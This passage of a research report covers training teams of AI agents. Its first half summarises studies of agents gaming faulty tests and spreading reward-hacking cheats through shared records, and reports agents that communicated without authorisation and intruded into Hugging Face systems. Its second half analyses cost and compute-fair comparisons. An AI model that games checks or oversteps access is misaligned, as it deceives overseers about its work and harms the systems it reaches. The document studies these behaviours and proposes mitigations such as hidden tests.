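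According to Zhang, most remedies for this kind of drift detect it rather than prevent it. One exception is CriticLean, which trains a critic of mathematical statements using results from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Updating the critic cannot loosen Lean's checks, but only some tasks have such a checker.

### A cheat in a shared record

Agents can also learn a cheat from one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with six commercial models. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test required a wrong result, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of one another's earlier programs, which usually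 showed whether the system had accepted them.

The table combines several experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| no teammates or shared record | 7% |
| a record containing only honest work | 4% |
| a record containing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| an accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

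In the first round, when the record was still empty and there was no example to copy, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

An accepted cheat may spread because the label seems to give permission, or because the code provides a working method. The results suggest that both matter. Changing only the label changed how many agents copied the cheat, which supports the first explanation. Many agents also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected, which supports the second.

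Warnings worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% when the record showed it as accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled programs, the number of cheating agents fell from 61 of 80 to 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the programs of six neighbours, and set one agent to cheat in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

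The effect depended on what the agents could still read. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

There is much less evidence for models other than GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounted for about 16,000 of the 20,111 agents. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible.

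### When the first cheater has learned to cheat in training

Most of the first cheats in Vaid's experiments came from examples the researcher had placed in the record. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that started with models that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Hu's team gave four open models background knowledge about a test environment with known weaknesses, then trained them with GRPO to pass its tests. All four began to pass tests without solving the problems.

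Two of these models then supplied programs to 14 other models that had not been trained this way. The programs were for different problems from the ones the 14 models had to solve. The table shows how often some of the 14 models cheated after reading programs from the trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

| Model reading the programs | After 3 programs | After 10 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
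| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

A small open model could therefore pass its cheat to much stronger ones. The other trained model, Gemma-3-12B, had learned a less natural-looking cheat, and fewer models copied it. Some weaker models may have had low copying rates because they didn't understand the method well enough to use it, not because they resisted cheating. Which models copy cheats most often also depends on the setting. In this study a Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, while in Vaid's experiments the one Claude model never did.

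On hard problems, cheating sometimes continued after its original source had left and only untrained agents were passing programs along. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating became more common as the comments justifying it became more persuasive.

A short calculation shows why hard problems matter. Suppose a small share x of the available programs are cheats, and each agent reads k programs. Its chance of reading a cheat is about kx. If it copies a cheat it has read with probability θ, and agents otherwise solve the problem honestly with probability u, then cheats make up about kθx / u of the programs that pass in the next round. The share of cheats therefore grows if

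kθ / u > 1

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, this factor is 0.63 if agents solve 80% of the problems honestly, so cheating dies out, but it is 2.5 if they solve only 20%, so cheating spreads. It spreads in the second case because there are fewer honest programs to dilute the cheating ones, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat.

Cheating in one role also affected other roles. When Hu and colleagues used a trained coder as a planner, it wrote its cheat into plans, and untrained coders carried out those plans. Orchestrators did not cheat, but they sometimes gave more work to agents that did. Having the coder or a separate agent review the code reduced the number of cheats that reached the final result, but the separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

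### When other agents report the cheating

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a study of 100 agents that worked together on 71 mathematical problems. In *Can AI agents police each other?*, Kumari (2026) reports that the agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and were instructed not to cheat. They could exchange messages, post on a public board and read accepted proofs in a shared library.

After the agents had solved 37 problems correctly, one of them found a weakness in the proof checker. The cheat spread through the library and private messages in about 27 minutes, and the agents used it to claim the other 34 problems. The system closed each problem after the first accepted proof, so honest agents lost the chance to solve it. Some of them gave up and began to cheat too.

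| Behaviour | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| cheated from the time they learned of the weakness | 9% |
| followed the rules at first, then cheated | 5% |
| reported or opposed the cheating | 24% |
| remained unaware of it | 62% |

Some agents checked suspicious proofs, warned others and proposed better checks for the system, although nobody had instructed them to report cheating. But they couldn't remove false proofs or reopen problems, and nobody was monitoring their reports in real time. Vaid's experiments suggest that the warnings also achieved little because they came after the system had accepted the cheat.

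The Indian Express reports that DeepMind's researchers argue against cutting off communication, because agents might then set up channels that nobody monitors. They recommend open channels that people can audit, along with graduated penalties and shared rules. The experiment did not test these proposals.

### If training rewarded such runs

The models that copied cheats in these three studies were not being trained during the experiments. Their behaviour changed because of what they read.

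If developers rewarded such runs, training could build the copied cheats into the model's weights. Suppose they used GRPO on Vaid's programming problems, sampled four outputs for each prompt, and rewarded programs for passing the visible tests. Honest programs always fail the faulty test, so in any group with both honest programs and cheats, only the cheats would have a positive advantage.

| Chance that an output cheats | Groups of four that contain both kinds |
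|---|---|
| 7%, as for agents working alone | 25% |
| 44%, as for agents with a cheating neighbour | 86% |
| 94%, as for agents that have seen an accepted cheat | 22% |

Copying can thus turn a rare cheat into one that training reinforces in most groups. When nearly every output cheats, most groups contain only cheating outputs and have no effect on the weights, but the groups that still include honest outputs make honest outputs less likely.

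It is unclear whether a model would learn from this only to copy cheats that it finds in a shared record, or would also start to cheat without an example. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats in training data would have lasting effects. Reinforcement learning built cheating into the weights of Hu and colleagues' source models, but those models were trained alone, so the result does not show what training on a whole team's runs would do.

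During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately communicated without authorisation and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion partly to reward hacking, which had increased and been reinforced in an earlier training run, and to agents adopting one another's goals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also describes the intrusion. More speculatively, agents could influence one another's training through which teammates they help, since earning more reward reinforces a teammate's behaviour.

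Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. It would make sense to base the training reward on hidden tests too, because an agent that copied a cheat for a visible test would then earn no reward for it. This would help only if the hidden tests were correct and the agents could not access them. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would also stop them from spreading.

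## Whether training a team beats training one model

Developers who train a team instead of one model take on problems such as free riding, role drift and collusion. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. The task divides into parts that need different skills.
2. Specialists learn those parts better than one model learns the whole task.
3. The gain from specialising exceeds the cost of coordination.
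4. The experiments that show a gain gave the single model a fair chance.

If the single model had fewer tokens, tools or turns than the team, a higher team score is weak evidence for the other premises.

### Does the task divide?

Using a team clearly helps with some work but can hurt with other work. When Zarov and colleagues let their trained model use up to eight specialists, its score on JobBench, a test of professional work, rose from 21.4% to 37.0%, but its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark, fell from 48.3% to 41.6%. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier studies, where teams tend to do better on work that can be done in parallel but can do worse on sequential or tightly coupled work because of communication overhead and coordination errors.

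It also matters whether the agents know different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves that if all agents start with the same information, their messages cannot add any information about the answer. Discussion can then help only by using more computation, which a single model can also do by thinking longer or answering several times. When the evidence is split among the agents, their messages can add information. Suppose three agents each hold one random bit, and the answer is whether the number of ones is odd. Any two of the bits reveal nothing about the answer, but all three determine it.

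In the calendar team, the planner, coder and tester all work from the same request. The tester adds new information only by running the program, which a single agent could also do.

Yang and colleagues found that teams gave equally accurate first answers with and without role prompts, which is the strongest evidence against the value of dividing the work. The prompts did divide the work, since all three agents stated a final answer in at most 12% of first rounds with roles, compared with at least 85% without them. With gpt-oss-120b, the largest of the three open models tested, first answers were five points more accurate without roles. However, none of these models had been trained for its role, so trained specialists might still do better.

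### Do specialists need fewer examples?

Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, compare how many training examples a team and a single model need. They split each answer into K consecutive segments and assign each segment to an agent with its own weights. The team's reward is the average of the segments' rewards. Their analysis makes these assumptions:

- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and outputs have a maximum length.
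- The weights stay within a fixed range, and a small change in them changes the output probabilities only slightly.
- The training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of examples N that is enough to come within ε of the best achievable reward is

one model: N = d / ε²

team, independent parts: N = max(dᵢ) / ε²

team, dependent parts: N = K² Σdᵢ / ε²

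Here d is the effective number of weights that training adjusts in the single model, and dᵢ is the number for agent i. Parts are independent if the reward for each segment does not depend on earlier segments. The table compares a team of three with a single model that has 30 million trainable weights.

| Trainable weights per specialist | Examples for independent parts, relative to one model | Examples for dependent parts, relative to one model |
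|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 1/27 | about the same |
| 10 million | 1/3 | 9 times as many |
| 30 million | the same | 27 times as many |

A team of K agents needs only 1/K as many examples as a single model if the parts of the task are independent and the specialists divide the single model's weights equally. The advantage disappears if each specialist has an adapter as large as the single model's. A team of planner, coder and tester is an unfavourable case because the parts are not independent, since the value of the code depends on the plan.

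The penalty for dependent parts may be too pessimistic. The factor K² arises because the bound requires K times the accuracy. Applying the single-model bound to the whole team, with all its weights counted together, gives Σdᵢ / ε², without K². All three formulas are also upper bounds on the number of examples needed, so a larger bound does not prove that a team learns more slowly.

Developers can also reward dependent parts as if they were independent. Let α be the largest difference this makes to the reward. Ignoring logarithms again, the team keeps its advantage if

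max(dᵢ) / d ≤ (1 − 2α/ε)²

When ε is 0.1 and the specialists have a third of the single model's weights, an α of 0.02 makes the right side 0.36, and the team still needs fewer examples. If α is 0.03, the right side is 0.16 and the team loses that advantage. If α is 0.05 or more, the analysis guarantees nothing for the team.

Su and Wu tested the predictions with one-layer networks on synthetic data and with Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics. The team needed fewer examples than the single model when each task combined several separate questions, but more when one agent had to think and another had to solve. Both results match the theory, but few developers need a team to answer unrelated questions.

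A team may improve after training even if its agents have not become better specialists. In Cao and colleagues' question-answering team, most of the gain seemed to depend on one agent doing another's job.

### What a team's runs cost

Zhang estimates the cost of one team run as

C = Σᵢ (Lᵢ × c(token) + Tᵢ × c(tool)) + C(orchestrator)

Lᵢ is the number of tokens agent i reads and writes, and Tᵢ is its number of tool calls. The example below uses invented numbers, with prices of $1 per million tokens and $0.001 per tool call. The calendar team has a fixed workflow, so there is no orchestrator to pay for.

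| | Tokens | Tool calls | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2,000 | 0 | $0.002 |
| Coder | 10,000 | 0 | $0.010 |
| Tester | 8,000 | 10 | $0.018 |
| Whole team | 20,000 | 10 | $0.030 |
| Single agent | 5,000 | 2 | $0.007 |

GRPO multiplies this cost by the group size. With eight runs per task, the team costs $0.24 per task and the single agent $0.056. Over 150 training steps of 64 tasks each, the total is about $2,300 for the team and $540 for the single agent, excluding weight updates. The single agent could make 34 attempts at each task for the price of the team's eight runs.

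Whether a team takes longer than a single agent depends on the task. Zhao and colleagues measured about five minutes per training step for a single coding agent and ten for a team of two. In the games, however, generating runs took 1.5 minutes for the team and 2.8 for the single agent, because the team finished in fewer turns.

Longer runs also take more compute. According to Zhang, most academic studies use runs of 10 to 100 steps, while Moonshot reports up to 4,000 for Kimi K2.6. A group of eight runs therefore takes at most 800 steps in a typical study, but would take 32,000 at Kimi's limit. That limit is for the product, and Moonshot's training runs may be shorter. Zhang warns that studies with short runs may overestimate how well credit assignment works in the long runs of deployed systems.

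Zarov and colleagues trained on much longer runs than most researchers do. The time limit for each run rose from two hours to just over five during training. Each group had 16 runs, so one task could take more than 80 hours of total running time, although the runs can proceed in parallel.

### Four scores on AIME 2024

AT-GRPO's results with Qwen3-8B allow a rough separation of the gain from the workflow and the gain from training.

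| AIME 2024, % solved | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Team of two | 36.6 | 57.0 |

The team's workflow added 18.3 points without any training, nearly half of the total gain of 38.7 points, and training the team added the other 20.4. Training the single agent added nothing to its score on this test but raised its score on AIME 2025 from 20.0% to 26.7%.

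The two settings differ in more than discussion between agents, which Zhao and colleagues describe as the only difference. In mathematics, one member of the team wrote Python programs and saw their output, while the single agent had no code tool. The team also had up to four turns, and the single agent had one. The Python tool could explain part of the 18.3 points, and learning to use it better could explain part of the 20.4.

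Another control let the single agent revise its answer over several turns. It solved 16.7% both before and after training, so extra turns alone did not help. But this agent had no code tool and received no new information between turns, whereas the team's agents could compare a reasoned answer with the output of a program. No control gave a single agent Python, four turns and the same training. If such an agent also reached 57%, dividing the work between two agents would have added nothing.

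The evidence from Plan-Path is better on this point. Zhao and colleagues found that agents trained separately did far worse there than the jointly trained team, even though one of the separately trained agents was assigned to write code. A code tool alone therefore probably does not explain the gap.

Training compute was unequal too. Every method trained for 150 steps, but two agents acting for four turns write up to eight outputs for every one that a single-turn agent writes. Zeng and colleagues used a fairer control by also testing their trained single agent with extra samples, extra turns and longer outputs.

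### Comparisons at equal compute

A discussion uses more tokens than its number of messages suggests, because the agents also read one another's work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many independent answers would use as many tokens as a discussion among K agents over T rounds:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the length of one answer divided by the combined length of the prompt and answer. With three agents, four rounds, and prompts as long as answers, r is 0.5 and k is 12 + 9 = 21. If every agent rereads all messages from all earlier rounds, k rises to 39. Such a team therefore uses 21 to 39 times as many tokens as one model answering once.

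Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies. Of 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single pass by one model, 53 no longer favoured the team when the model could answer several times. Against baselines with several samples or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. In one audited study, by Choi and colleagues, a single run averaged 67.0%, five agents debating averaged 71.5%, and a majority vote over five separate answers averaged 74.7%. The debate scored 4.5 points higher than the single run, but the vote scored higher than both and used fewer tokens than the debate.

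Other tests from 2026 also found no advantage for teams under equal limits. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens. Single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several facts. Their theory predicts that teams become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long context. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) optimised the prompts of a planner, an executor and a critic while keeping the weights fixed. With equal numbers of model calls, the team did not beat a single agent with optimised prompts. When the team used two to three times the compute, both scored 73.9%.

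These results weaken the case for teams in general, but the experiments did not test role training. Zarov and colleagues did test a jointly trained team, using a model of 120 billion parameters. They compared the team, which had up to eight hires, with a single agent given as many output tokens, and with eight agents that worked independently before the same model selected one answer.

| Benchmark, score in % | One agent | One agent, as many tokens as the team | Eight independent agents and a selector | Team with up to eight hires |
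|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 37.0 |
| DRACO (research reports) | 50.5 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| IMO-ProofBench (advanced proofs) | 23.8 | 38.8 | 34.8 | 39.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 19.3 | 20.7 | 35.8 | 28.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 48.3 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 41.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (hard coding tasks) | 27.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

On the 11 benchmarks where the team beat one agent, giving the single agent extra tokens was enough to recover about four fifths of the gain. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the team led the eight independent agents by less than a point. The team had a clearer advantage in speed, taking about a third as long as the single agent with extra tokens, for example 48 minutes instead of 132 on each proof.

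All four columns use the same trained weights, so they compare ways of running one model. None shows how well the model would have done if it had been trained as a single agent with the same amount of compute. About 90% of its training tokens came from team runs, so it may be less practised at working alone.

Another comparison suggests that training did help the model work in a team. Its average score rose by 3.6 points when it could hire others, while the same team software lowered the average score of Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia trained from the same base model, by 2.7 points. Part of this difference may come from familiarity with the software rather than better coordination.

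Most role-training experiments use models much smaller than those at the frontier. Zhao and colleagues used models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the models trained in *TeamTR* had at most 8 billion. Zarov and colleagues describe even their 120-billion-parameter model as below the frontier. Stronger models may need less help from specialists, or they may follow instructions and use reports better, so the results could change in either direction.

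### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test starts both options from the same model and training problems, and gives them the same resources.

| Resource | What to hold equal |
|---|---|
| Tokens | everything the agents read and write, including repeated histories |
| Tools | the single agent can use every tool that any team member has, and sees the same results |
| Turns | the single agent can act and receive feedback as many times as the whole team |
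| Training compute | total computation for generating runs and updating weights, plus the same effort spent on choosing settings |

A single agent given as many turns as the team should be allowed to use its tokens on one long attempt, several revisions or a vote over separate answers, rather than having to imitate the team. Researchers should choose among these methods on a separate set of problems, because picking the best result on the test problems would favour the single agent.

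Because it is hard to match every resource exactly, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes counting a team's higher score as a gain from coordination only if the baseline used at least as much of the resources in question. Under the same rule, a team has shown no such gain if it does no better than a baseline that used no more than the team did. AT-GRPO's lead on AIME fits neither case, because the team scored higher but also used more, so the rule does not settle whether coordination helped.

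The test also needs more than two systems, because each comparison shows something different. The last column gives AT-GRPO's AIME 2024 results where available.

| Comparison | What the difference measures | AT-GRPO, in points |
|---|---|---|
| untrained team and untrained single agent | the workflow | +18.3 |
| trained team and untrained team | all training within the workflow, including general practice in mathematics | +20.4 |
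| trained team and a team of copies of the trained single agent | training for particular roles | not measured |
| trained team and trained single agent | whether the team was worth training | +38.7, with unequal resources |

AIME is too small to settle any of these questions. With 30 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about nine points, compared with about two points on a 500-problem test. Researchers should also repeat the training with several random seeds, because performance in Zeng and colleagues' single runs often rose and then declined.

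Evaluations should measure response time separately from accuracy. Unlike a single chain of thought, a team can work in parallel, so one that only matches a single model's accuracy may still be worth training if users need the answer sooner.
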